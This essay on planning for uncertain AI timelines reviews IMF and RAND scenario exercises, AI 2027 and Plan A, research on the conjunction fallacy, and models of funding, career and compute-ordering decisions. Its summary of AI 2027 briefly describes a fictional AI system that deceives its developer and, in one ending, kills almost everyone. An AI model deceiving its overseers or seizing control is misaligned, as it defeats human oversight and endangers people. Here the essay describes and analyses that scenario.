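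*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), holds capability fixed and varies adoption across two scenarios. Both assume that AI matches human experts within five years, as the heads of leading AI companies predict, which is much faster than the median economic forecast. In "baseline diffusion", regulation, public resistance and infrastructure shortages slow AI's spread, and investors begin to doubt the companies' projections in 2027. In "runaway diffusion", AI spreads through the economy with few restrictions.

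The IMF convened about 30 of its staff and 15 outside experts in December 2025 and divided them into six groups. In one session the groups worked out what would happen if policy stayed the same, and in the next they let governments respond. The groups produced a list of pressures, without quantities or probabilities. For example, revenue from wage taxes shrinks while the need for social spending grows, and this is worse under runaway diffusion. Borrowing for data centres and inflated share prices could also cause financial trouble well before AI raises productivity much.

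The word "baseline" is unfortunate here because economists normally use it for the outcome they consider most likely. Barhoumi and colleagues give no reason to think this scenario is the most likely, and in their own account of the workshop they deny that policymakers can assume any single baseline future for AI.

The five British scenarios omit a future like the IMF's slower scenario, baseline diffusion, in which machines can do most jobs but many firms and countries don't use them. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, though it concedes that this might not hold. A consistency check removes combinations that seem incoherent to the participants, so it can remove a future that later happens. Someone planning retraining programmes would benefit from adding the IMF's scenario to the British five.

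### AI 2027 as a story

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is almost entirely about one future. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems take over more and more of its research. Chinese spies steal one of the models. In the autumn of 2027, the company finds signs that its newest system is deceiving it, and the story splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain carries on and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems that people can monitor more easily, and a small committee ends up in control of the most powerful technology in the world.

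The dates rely heavily on the group's timelines model, but a model of task lengths cannot generate events involving spies or committees. To develop those events, the group wrote one period, asked what would most plausibly happen next, and wrote that, discarding many drafts. The group also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

Their supplementary forecasts have probability distributions, but the story as a whole has no probability attached. It was also easy to misread, because its title includes a year but doesn't show that 2027 was the authors' most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. A company can use the story to test whether its security would withstand a determined government. But the two endings, although very different, share the same history up to the autumn of 2027, so the student with the five-year doctorate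 learns nothing from either about a world in which progress is slow.

The scenario's admirers point to its record of predictions. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by one of the scenario's co-authors, credits it with predicting the rise of coding agents in early 2026. This deserves some weight because the authors made their predictions publicly and in detail. But a long narrative contains so many specific claims that a supporter can always find some that came true. A fair score would need a complete list of the scenario's claims and a comparison with what other forecasters expected at the time.

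### Plan A as a recommended path

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year account of what the group would like to happen, with more than a dozen supplements on how to carry it out. It starts from a situation like that of *AI 2027*, then assumes that the American government makes only good choices while everyone else acts in their own interest and tries to thwart America when that benefits them. Futurists call this kind of scenario normative, in contrast to exploratory scenarios such as those of the OECD or the British government.

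The plan depends on a deal with China that neither side can gain by cheating on. In *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They trace existing chips through customer records and the electricity use of large data centres, and move them to licensed sites where each government can inspect the other's work. The group estimates that inspectors would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It calculates that a country training AI in secret on the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

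This calculation determines how fast the plan should move. The two governments risk losing control of the AI if they go too fast, but going too slowly gives a cheat time to catch up. Treaties also tend to collapse, and cheaper hardware would eventually allow anyone to train a dangerous system. The governments therefore have a decade or two to get what they want from the agreement.

This exercise produces a standard of comparison and a list of things to do. Voters can ask a politician who proposes a ban on data centres where it would lead and whether that is better than Plan A. The monitoring technology for the licensed sites doesn't exist yet and would take one or two years to develop. The post's author has recently recommended grants to organisations that are working on it. People can commit to supporting this work today, and it may be useful even if most of the plan never happens.

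The estimate of 98.5 per cent is for the share of chips found and has no bearing on the chance of a deal. According to the blog post, the group considers China's consent plausible because China also worries about AI and would gain from an enforced tie while it is behind. By design, the plan does not address whether America would make one good choice after another. A funder choosing between Plan A and a more modest proposal has to answer that question and consider what half of Plan A would be worth if the other half failed.

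### RAND's games

In a scenario game, the organisers write the opening situation and the players decide how to respond. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the organisation has run hundreds of simulations about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most things people can. In its *Infinite Potential* series, players face a plausible crisis and say what they would do immediately and in the longer run.

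RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026) draws on 26 games about economic disruption, held between April 2025 and May 2026. Most had 10 to 16 players and lasted two hours. The players came from the United States, Europe and Asia, and included former officials, heads of businesses and civil-society groups, AI policy specialists and think-tank researchers. Note-takers filled in a standard template, an AI tool summarised the notes, and the researchers checked the result. Another RAND report covers 26 games with five scenarios, and RAND's European report covers 17 games. The first two reports share a scenario, and the European games may overlap with the others, so adding the three totals would probably count some games twice.

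In almost every economic game, the players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining or unemployment insurance could help them. They expected income-tax revenue to fall as demand for public spending rose, and feared that a few AI companies would become powerful enough to resist governments. They found no good way to handle competition with China, since rapid adoption could destabilise the country at home and slow adoption could weaken its position abroad. The recommendations include monitoring the labour market in real time and authorising emergency spending in advance.

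None of this is evidence of what would happen. The organisers assumed the crisis, so players who conclude that it would overwhelm the safety net are partly repeating the premise. Running 26 games instead of one makes it less likely that a single forceful player determined the findings, but it does not make the premise more probable. RAND attaches no probabilities to the scenarios. The players were not a random sample, and in a two-hour discussion they did not have to win an election or live with the consequences of a mistake.

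Games can provide evidence about how decision-makers reason. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report that players' advice to the American government depended on how much time they thought it had, which depended on what each of them meant by AGI. Those who believed that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. A ministry that discovers such a disagreement in a game can settle its definitions before a crisis. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, found that players in another game similarly gave priority to preparing a detailed response plan in advance.

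### What scenarios do to judgement

Psychologists have known since the 1980s that a good story distorts people's sense of probability. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice, to 142 students. They asked which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second answer. It cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For any two events A and B,

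P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

Tversky and Kahneman called the error the conjunction fallacy. They also tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the suspension with an invasion. Adding a cause made the event seem more than three times as likely, although specifying that cause excluded every other way relations might have broken down.

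Asking for counts instead of percentages can make people less likely to judge A and B together more probable than A alone. In another of their experiments, people estimated what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65 per cent gave the second group the higher figure, but only 25 per cent did when the question asked how many men out of 100. Counting cases makes it easier to notice that one group contains the other. Monte Carlo simulation has this advantage over a narrative, because it produces runs that can be counted, and the runs in which both A and B happen are always among those in which A happens.

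The Linda problem concerns one description at a time, whereas a scenario exercise usually presents several. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring experts' political predictions, tested such exercises in the early 1990s and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Experts on Canada and Japan gave probabilities for sets of outcomes that covered every possibility, such as Quebec seceding or not. They then worked through detailed scenarios leading to the different outcomes and gave probabilities again. These should have added up to 1, but the totals were well above it. Each future had become easier to imagine, so each seemed more likely, and the experts did not lower the others to compensate. The open-minded experts, who had better forecasting records in Tetlock's other research, were more susceptible than those who saw everything through one big idea.

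Both results concern stated probabilities, but a planner might reply that scenarios are meant to improve decisions. Shardul Phadnis, Chris Caplice, Yossi Sheffi and Mahender Singh studied such decisions in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2015). In field experiments, transport professionals judged long-range infrastructure investments before and after evaluating them in scenarios. Their opinion of an investment improved if it was useful in the scenario and worsened if it was not. Contrary to a common claim for the method, using several scenarios did not make them less confident overall, but it made them favour more flexible investments.

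This is the most relevant of the three studies because it tested practitioners on choices from their own field. If one scenario can move an expert's judgement in either direction, whoever selects the scenarios has considerable influence over the decision. The experiments could not establish whether the flexible investments were better, since that would have taken decades.

### Whether detail misleads or informs

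Sceptics of *AI 2027* and Plan A can use these experiments to make a strong case. Suppose Plan A requires the United States to seek a deal, China to accept it, inspectors to find nearly all the chips, and the agreement to last until 2040. If each step has a 70 per cent chance given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance that all four succeed is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. Every supplement that explains how a step might work makes the plan more convincing, but readers tend not to notice that a supplement also makes the full plan less likely if it adds a requirement.

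Defenders of detailed scenarios answer that nobody can check a plan that lacks detail. "Slow down AI by agreement with China" sounds at least as likely as Plan A, but it omits that the timetable depends on how many chips the inspectors miss. Because Plan A gives a figure of 1.5 per cent, a critic can ask whether the decade or two would still be available at 10 per cent. Similarly, a forecast that AI will automate coding in 2027 gives a company no reason to protect its models from theft, but a story in which spies steal a model does. The company can then review its defences without first deciding whether to believe the date.

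Scenarios are useful for finding weaknesses in a plan, but not for estimating probabilities. A ministry that finds a hole in its plan while reading Open Frontier has learned something about the plan, however unlikely that scenario is. Whether to pay for a repair is a separate question, which the vividness of the story shouldn't influence. One precaution is to write down probabilities for a few broad outcomes, adding up to 100 per cent, before anyone reads or writes the narratives. The planner would then revise the probabilities only for a reason that can be stated without retelling the story. Another precaution is to have someone other than the plan's supporters choose the scenarios, or to use a computer to search for futures in which the plan fails.

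## Estimating what funding and careers achieve under different arrival dates

A funder who has put probabilities on early and late arrival still doesn't know which future to prepare for. A scenario with a 10 per cent chance can deserve most of the money if money would accomplish a lot there and little anywhere else. The missing quantity is leverage, the difference that a given amount of resources would make if a particular scenario came true. For work that helps in only one scenario *s*,

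expected value = p(s) × L(s)

where *p(s)* is the scenario's probability and *L(s)* is the leverage available in it. Work that helps in several scenarios is worth the sum of these products. This is the expected-utility formula again, with each payoff measured as an improvement on doing nothing.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, Forethought, January 2026) estimates leverage under three dates by which AI research and development might be fully automated: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It does not estimate how likely each date is. In the 2027 scenario, the world is much like today's, and one of the current leading American companies is the first to automate the research. People working on AI safety have plenty of money but little time to spend it. By 2035, China may have taken the lead, and other companies may have overtaken today's front-runners.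 By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to be ahead, and AI capabilities probably grow more slowly after automation than in the earlier scenarios.

Some projects suit one arrival date much better than another. Recruiting school pupils to AI safety, backing candidates for junior political office and building a safety field in China all take many years to produce results. Detailed plans for using today's safety techniques are most valuable if there is no time to invent better ones.

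### Takeover risk and the value of the future

Taylor and MacAskill distinguish two ways of improving the long-term future. One is to make it less likely that AI systems seize control from humanity, and the other is to improve what happens if they don't. Let *q* be the probability of avoiding a takeover and *V* the value of the future if people avoid it. The gains are then

reducing takeover risk: Δq × V
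improving the future without takeover: q × ΔV

where Δ stands for the change that the work brings about. Arguments for concentrating on early arrival usually discuss only Δq. But preventing a takeover accomplishes less if a dictator or an engineered pandemic ruins the future anyway, so *V* matters too.

It isn't obvious which date offers the larger Δq. Early arrival probably means more danger to remove and fewer people working on it. Late arrival gives those people time to invest, recruit and learn. The Forethought note puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, at 10 to 25 per cent a year. At those rates, its resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035. But governments and other funders would also have had eight more years to notice the problem, so each extra dollar might matter less.

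*V* also depends on the date. If capabilities grow more slowly, institutions have more warning and can use AI systems still under human control to help them respond. More years of research should also leave everyone better prepared. However, Taylor and MacAskill expect worse outcomes under authoritarian governments, and they think China's influence will grow with time. A longer wait also means more years in which AI could help someone make a biological weapon before anyone has AI good enough to prevent it.

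For work on improving the future, the probability *q* favours late dates, because more people will have worked on preventing takeover by then. But today's models learn from human writing, which may make them unusually easy to align with human values, and a later kind of AI might lack this advantage. Taylor and MacAskill can't tell whether ΔV rises or falls with time. It might fall because people concerned about AI safety have close ties to the leading companies now and could lose that access if governments or Chinese firms took over from those companies.

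Their advice therefore varies by audience. They advise researchers and policy specialists who can start working on takeover risk immediately to focus on the early scenario, and funders of the same work to focus on dates closer to 2035. They tentatively suggest 2045 for people who want to improve the future after a successful transition.

### Where the estimates come from

Taylor and MacAskill estimate that, without a takeover, the future is worth 30 to 50 per cent more if automation comes in 2035 rather than 2027, and 55 to 90 per cent more if it comes in 2035 rather than 2045. They treat a future as valuable only if it is close to the best achievable one, and multiply four probabilities to estimate the chance of reaching such a future. Each probability assumes success on the rows above it. Each cell gives Taylor's figure first, then MacAskill's.

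| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly all resources | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough of the people in power have good enough values | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and strike good bargains with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
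| Product, as published | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

The 30 to 50 per cent figure comes from dividing the 2035 products by the 2027 ones, which gives 1.29 for Taylor and 1.54 for MacAskill. Dividing the 2035 products by the 2045 ones gives 1.93 and 1.58. Taylor's 2045 column contains an arithmetic error, since her four probabilities multiply to 0.157, not 0.14. Correcting it lowers her ratio to about 1.75.

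Taylor shows much of her reasoning only for the first row. For 2027, she gives China a 10 per cent chance of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else, and the United States an 85 per cent chance. She puts the chance that a few people would then seize control at 50 per cent for China and 22 per cent for the United States. The total risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24 per cent, which leaves the 76 per cent in the table. By 2035, she expects the Chinese share of the risk to have tripled and coups in the United States to be less than half as likely, so the total falls slightly.

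Most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the rows on values and reflection, whose numbers Taylor calls illegible guesses. If those two rows were the same at every date, arrival in 2035 would make the future worth only 4 to 6 per cent more than arrival in 2027. The advantage depends just as much on the assumption that only near-best futures count. If every other future without takeover were worth half as much as a near-best one, the advantage would fall to between 2 and 5 per cent.

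Most of the products differ by a factor of four or five between the two sets of estimates, but the ratios are similar. This similarity is weak support for the ratios, since the two people who made the estimates were working on the same note and discussing the same arguments. They admit in the Forethought note that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked 2027 first. They had expected the latest dates to look best and changed their minds after considering China's influence. They regard the split between Δq and *V* as more important than the numbers, and the split still applies however the numbers in the table change.

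### The case for concentrating on early arrival

Suppose a researcher could reduce takeover risk by 1.5 percentage points if automation comes in 2027, but by only 1 point if it comes in 2035. If the future is worth 1.4 times as much in the later scenario, the researcher's leverage is 1.5 for 2027 and 1 × 1.4 = 1.4 for 2035, which favors preparing for 2027. But if the scenarios have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, their expected values are 0.30 and 0.56, which favors preparing for 2035. With these probabilities, preparing for 2027 would be better only if the researcher could reduce the risk in that scenario by more than 2.8 points.

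Someone who accepts Lifland's median of 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher would use different probabilities. With 0.5 for 2027 and 0.3 for 2035, the early scenario scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.42. So the dispute over timelines still matters, though it isn't the only thing that does.

The example also assumes that work aimed at one date is useless at the other. Advocates of concentrating on early arrival reject this assumption. A method for detecting deception in today's models may still be useful in 2035, and so may the researchers who trained by developing it. If the project aimed at 2027 would also reduce the risk by half a point in 2035, it gains another 0.4 × 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.28. Its total becomes 0.58, slightly more than the 0.56 for a project that helps only in 2035.

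People who favor preparing for early arrival give three other reasons. They know which companies and what kind of AI they would be dealing with in 2027, so they can choose their projects better. If catastrophe is likely only when progress is very fast, most of the danger is in the early scenarios, even if those are improbable. And a researcher who prepares for 2027 can switch to slower projects if nothing has happened by 2028, whereas one who prepares for 2035 cannot get the lost years back if AI arrives early.

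This last argument is strong for people who already have the right skills and contacts, but much weaker for slow projects. A new research field that needs ten years to mature will not be ready in 2035 if its founders spend 2026 and 2027 on something else. Betting on early arrival can also damage credibility. In his Forethought essay, Ord warns that people worried about AI may lose influence if many years pass without the transformation they talked about.

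### Careers and projects that take years to pay off

Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge against early arrival by putting somewhat more effort into preparing for it than its probability alone would warrant. He suspects that people who already work on AI safety are betting on early arrival rather than hedging against it. In his Forethought essay, he argues that this group probably undervalues slow work, such as starting organisations, training students and writing books. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, which asks people to donate part of their income. It now has more than 10,000 members, and he says it has had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone.

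His example is a book, which he thinks needs about five years to be planned, sold, written, published and read widely enough to matter. He no longer thinks it is too late to start another one. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80 per cent of the expected value it would have without that risk. The same calculation applies to the student's doctorate, which had to be worth at least 1/(1 − p) times as much as the alternative.

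A book's payoff can be treated as a lump sum, but a career pays off year by year, and training also uses up working years. Let *S(t)* be the probability that transformative AI has not arrived after *t* years. Someone with *N* working years left can start a useful job now or spend *T* years training for a better one. Suppose that work counts only if it happens before transformative AI arrives, and that the chance of arrival is the same in every year that begins without it. Adding up the expected working years in each job shows how many times as much the better job must achieve per year:

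break-even ratio = (1 − S(N)) / (S(T) − S(N))

For a very long career, *S(N)* approaches zero and the ratio approaches 1/S(T), the old formula. The ratios below assume 30 working years left.

| Training | No transformative AI | 1-in-5 chance every five years | 1-in-2 chance every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year career change | 1.07 | 1.13 | 1.33 |
| Five-year doctorate | 1.20 | 1.37 | 2.03 |

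A two-year career change is easy to justify even for someone who expects AI soon, because the new job only has to be a third better than the old one. With the same expectations about AI, a doctorate has to double what the student achieves each year. The student can reduce the required gain by choosing a thesis whose early chapters would be useful on their own.

The table leaves out neglectedness. Ord points out that AI safety and governance will probably have more workers later, so a year of direct work may do more good now than after the training. If a year now does twice as much good, every ratio in the table doubles, and even the two-year career change at Ord's odds needs to lead to a job 2.3 times as good. Ord thinks neglectedness can matter more than the chance of finishing too late. Overall, he guesses that an option needing five to ten years would still be a person's best about half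 the time.

### How much of the future to discount for neglectedness

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, tried to measure this effect. He compared safety work for "soon" scenarios, with human-level AI within 20 years, and "later" ones, with AI 20 to 70 years away. He assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred. In that case the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work done, and an extra unit of work adds an amount proportional to 1/r, where *r* is the total. The ratio of the two values is then

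v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here *S* and *L* stand for soon and later, *p* is the probability of the scenario and *n* is how relevant today's work would be to it. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied the estimates. The median ratios were 0.22 for probability, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total resources, and their product is 3.3. By these estimates, an extra unit of work was about three times as valuable if aimed at the soon scenario, even though that scenario was less than a quarter as likely as the later one.

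The result reverses if the later problem would receive less than about three times the resources of the sooner one, and one of the five estimates of this ratio was only 1.4. The result almost disappears if returns diminish more slowly. If an extra unit adds 1/√r instead of 1/r, the last factor falls from 10 to about 3.2, and the product falls to 1.04. Multiplying the lowest estimates for all the factors gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153.

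In a second model, work done today attracts more work in future, so a 1 per cent increase in the total so far remains a 1 per cent increase permanently. The value of new work then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much as the soon one. The ratio of the value of work on the soon problem to work on the later one is then 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later problem is about 50 per cent more valuable. Cotton-Barratt considered both models too extreme and expected the truth to lie between them. They weakly favoured more attention to the soon scenario and suggested that work on the later one should mainly aim to bring more people into the field.

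### How fast a funder should spend

Cotton-Barratt's models are about where to direct effort. A funder with an endowment also has to decide how much to spend this year, because money left invested grows but may be spent too late.

In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Michael Dickens built a simple model in which a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research. If there has been too little research when AI arrives, everyone dies. Otherwise, the funder can spend the remaining money on other good causes, and the benefit equals the logarithm of that amount. Both the arrival date and the amount of research needed are uncertain.

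| Median arrival | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| In ten years | 5% a year in the first decade, then 1–2% |
| Around 2050 | Up to 3% a year, in the decades around the median |
| In 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

An earlier arrival date raises the best spending rate only slightly, because leftover money has value in the model. In an earlier draft, leftover money had no value, and the best plan was to spend a far larger share each decade, sometimes everything. The return on saving affects the spending rate at least as much as the arrival date does. When a reader asked about people instead of money, Dickens reran the model with a 20 per cent annual return on recruiting and a workforce at 1 per cent of the size needed. With a median arrival date of 2050, the best plan was to only recruit until 2050.

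Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, added many details. Their funder buys research and influence over AI developers. Both lose value over time, influence much faster, and influence also gets more expensive as others compete for it. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so that spending achieves little at first, then a lot, then little again. They set the difficulty by asking how likely success would be if AI arrived that year: 25 per cent in the easy case, 10 in the medium one and 4 in the hard one. These were the best average rates for 2022 to 2030, as shares of the funder's capital per year:

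| Median arrival | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | about 25% | about 30% | about 35% |
| 2040 | about 18% | about 12% | about 8% |
| 2050 | about 15% | about 10% | 5 to 6.5% |

If the problem is harder, the funder should spend faster when AI is near and more slowly when it is far away. A funder with little time has to reach the steep part of the curve at once, while one with more time does better by saving until there is enough money to get there. For the same reason, a funder with $400 million instead of the assumed $4 billion should save, and one with $40 billion should spend at a much higher rate.

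All of this depends on about 40 inputs, and Cook admits to having thought about some of them for only five minutes. When he drew nearly all of them at random, the best constant rate was 4 to 6 per cent, far below 35 per cent but still above the community's actual rate, which Cook and Corlouer put at no more than 3 per cent. They consider the treatment of outside research the model's biggest weakness, especially for people who expect AI late. The funder's schedule hardly matters if universities and companies will solve the problem anyway.

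A commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought its 2 per cent discount rate, which mostly accounts for the risk of other global catastrophes, was much too high. A lower rate favours saving. Losing a major funder turned out to be the greater risk. More than half of the wealth that Cook and Corlouer counted belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed less than three weeks after they published. In their model, halving the budget cuts the chance of success by about 30 per cent.

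Cook later estimated how much a funder's chance of success falls if they confidently plan for the wrong forecast. He compared a short-timelines forecast, with a median of 2027, and a medium one, with a median of 2039. A funder who plans for 2039 when the short forecast is correct has a 17.8 per cent chance of success, against 21.3 per cent with the right plan. A funder who plans for 2027 when the medium forecast is correct has a 12.7 per cent chance, against 17.2 per cent with the right plan. Correcting the mistake therefore raises the chance of success by about 20 per cent in relative terms in the first case and 35 per cent in the second. (Cook's summary swaps these two figures.) The argument that people can switch to slower projects if AI fails to arrive doesn't apply to funders who have already spent their money.

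Small errors in a funder's confidence do little harm. A funder whose confidence in the short forecast rises from 40 to 60 per cent gains almost nothing by changing the schedule, so better forecasts are mainly valuable to funders who are nearly certain of one date.

### Whether anyone can use the money in time

In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Emily Oehlsen, president of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports that it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. She gives her own shorter timelines as one reason for the increase, though she thinks most of the work is worth doing even if AI takes longer. The other reason, which doesn't depend on AI arriving early, is that she expects a wave of new donations. Organisations need time to hire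 and plan before they can use those donations well, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. One team at Coefficient Giving plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years, while the others hedge across a range of dates.

Dickens assumed that a funder could turn any sum into research instantly. Taylor and MacAskill assumed almost the opposite for 2027, which is the main reason they point funders towards 2035. A billion dollars in commitments suggests that they underestimated how much money organisations could take on at short notice, but a commitment isn't yet research, and some of these grants run for two or three years. *we need unhobbled donors*, written a few months before the 2026 American midterms, argues for giving quickly in politics, because a donation that arrives after an election can't affect it.

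Oehlsen says staff time is the main limit on Coefficient Giving's growth. According to *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a forum post about the same funder's hiring, one fewer grantmaker usually means millions of dollars go unspent for another year. If that is right, an experienced person who can start evaluating grants this winter would achieve far more in the 2027 scenario than another donor would.

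## How companies decide how much computing capacity to order

Companies that sell AI face the same timing problem as funders, with far more money at stake. They order computing capacity a year or two before they can use it, and risk having too little for their customers or so much that machines sit idle. The simplest version of this decision is the newsvendor problem, named after a newspaper seller who buys the day's copies in the morning and cannot return the unsold ones.

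### The newsvendor rule

Let *cᵤ* be the cost of each unit of capacity that the company turns out to lack, and *cₒ* the cost of each unit it turns out not to need. *F(Q)* is the probability that demand will be *Q* units or less. Suppose the company has decided on *Q* units and is considering one more. The extra unit saves *cᵤ* if demand exceeds *Q* and wastes *cₒ* if it doesn't, so it is worth ordering as long as

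cᵤ × (1 − F(Q)) > cₒ × F(Q)

or, rearranged,

F(Q) < cᵤ/(cᵤ + cₒ)

The company should therefore keep adding units until the probability that it can meet all demand reaches cᵤ/(cᵤ + cₒ). If a shortage and a surplus are equally costly, it should order for median demand. If a shortage costs nine times as much as a surplus, it should order enough to be 90 per cent sure of meeting demand. The claim that governments lose more by being unprepared for AI than by preparing too early is the same kind of comparison.

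Suppose a company thinks that demand at the delivery date has a 30% chance of being three times today's, a 40% chance of being five times and a 30% chance of being ten times. One unit of capacity serves today's demand. The table gives the expected cost of each order, with the lowest in bold.

| cᵤ and cₒ | cᵤ/(cᵤ + cₒ) | Order for 3x | Order for 5x | Order for 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.67 | 5.8 | **3.6** | 4.1 |
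| 2 and 8 | 0.20 | **5.8** | 7.8 | 32.8 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.90 | 26.1 | 14.1 | **4.1** |

The company in the second row could go bankrupt if it bought too much, so its *cₒ* is high. Companies with identical forecasts can therefore rationally place orders that differ by more than a factor of three, and none of them should order for average demand, which is 5.9 times today's demand.

Better forecasts are worth more to some companies than to others. If each missing unit of capacity costs a company 2 and each unused unit costs 1, its best order jumps from 5x to 10x when the probability of tenfold growth rises from 0.30 to just over a third. If those costs are 9 and 1, the company should order 10x at either probability, and even at 0.11.

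### What executives have said

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, talked through this calculation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. Anthropic had begun the year with annualised revenue (the current rate scaled up to a full year) of about $10 billion, after growing roughly tenfold every year. Two more years of tenfold growth would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But if Anthropic ordered $1 trillion of computing a year and its revenue reached only $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Revenue would be $250 billion if growth were fivefold, or $100 billion if the tenfold growth came a year late.

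Amodei also illustrated the economics of an AI company with invented round numbers, in which $50 billion of computing serves customers who pay $150 billion. With these numbers, each dollar of capacity the company lacks costs it two dollars of profit, and each surplus dollar costs it at most one, as in the first row of the table. More generally, if surplus capacity is worthless, cᵤ/(cᵤ + cₒ) equals the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Higher margins, which Amodei described as a buffer, therefore justify a larger order.

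Bankruptcy complicates the rule because a few surplus units cost a company little, but enough of them would destroy it. A company can handle this by capping its order at what it could survive. Suppose the company with costs of 9 and 1 would fail if it had more than four surplus units. To survive threefold growth, it can order at most seven units, which raises its expected cost from 4.1 to 10.1. Amodei described a similar compromise at Anthropic, which he said had bought enough for strong growth but not for the full tenfold increase, and would be in financial trouble only if things went very badly.

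Patel found this caution hard to reconcile with Amodei's forecast that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within one to three years. Patel argued that such AI would be worth trillions even without customers, because it could do research. Amodei answered that revenue might lag behind the technology by one to five years, and that research brings diminishing returns once a company spends $50 billion a year on it. The possible lag in revenue is enough to justify caution, since ordering capacity a year or two too early would be ruinous. The claim about research is less certain, because it assumes that AI systems won't speed up research enough to offset the diminishing returns, which forecasters of an intelligence explosion dispute.

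Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for larger orders in September 2025. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that it would be worse to build for superintelligence in five years if it was possible in three (Fortune, 2025). He told investors that, in the worst case, Meta might have to slow new construction for a while until it needed all the capacity it had built (Gizmodo, 2025). He also said that Meta was in no danger of going out of business, whereas smaller AI companies might run out of cash (Republic World, 2025).

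Sundar Pichai had made a similar case in the *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024) of Alphabet, Google's parent company. When an analyst asked whether the industry might have too much capacity by 2025, Pichai answered that underinvesting was dramatically riskier than overinvesting, because Google could use spare machines elsewhere in its business.

Amodei expected the technology sooner than either date in Zuckerberg's example, yet he argued for more restraint. The rule can explain this, because Meta and Google have other uses for surplus capacity and large profits to absorb a loss. But when Pichai spoke, Alphabet's capital spending (on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers) was $13 billion a quarter. It is now about four times that, and more of that spending would be hard to absorb.

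These statements are weak evidence of how the companies decide, since executives have reason to defend what they are already spending. The rule can also justify almost any order afterwards if nobody wrote down the costs in advance, and Amodei suspected that some of his rivals never had. OpenAI's spending is harder to explain with the rule than Meta's or Google's, because OpenAI plans to spend enormous sums without an older business to support it. Its plans fit the rule only if it expects faster growth, thinks a shortage would be especially costly, or expects somebody else to bear much of the loss.

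### Anthropic's shortage in 2026

In May 2026 Amodei told a developer conference that Anthropic had planned for annual growth of anywhere from slight to tenfold. Tenfold was therefore the top of the planned range, not the central forecast. CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth* quotes him as saying that revenue and usage instead grew at an 80-fold annualised rate in the first quarter, which was why the company was short of computing power.

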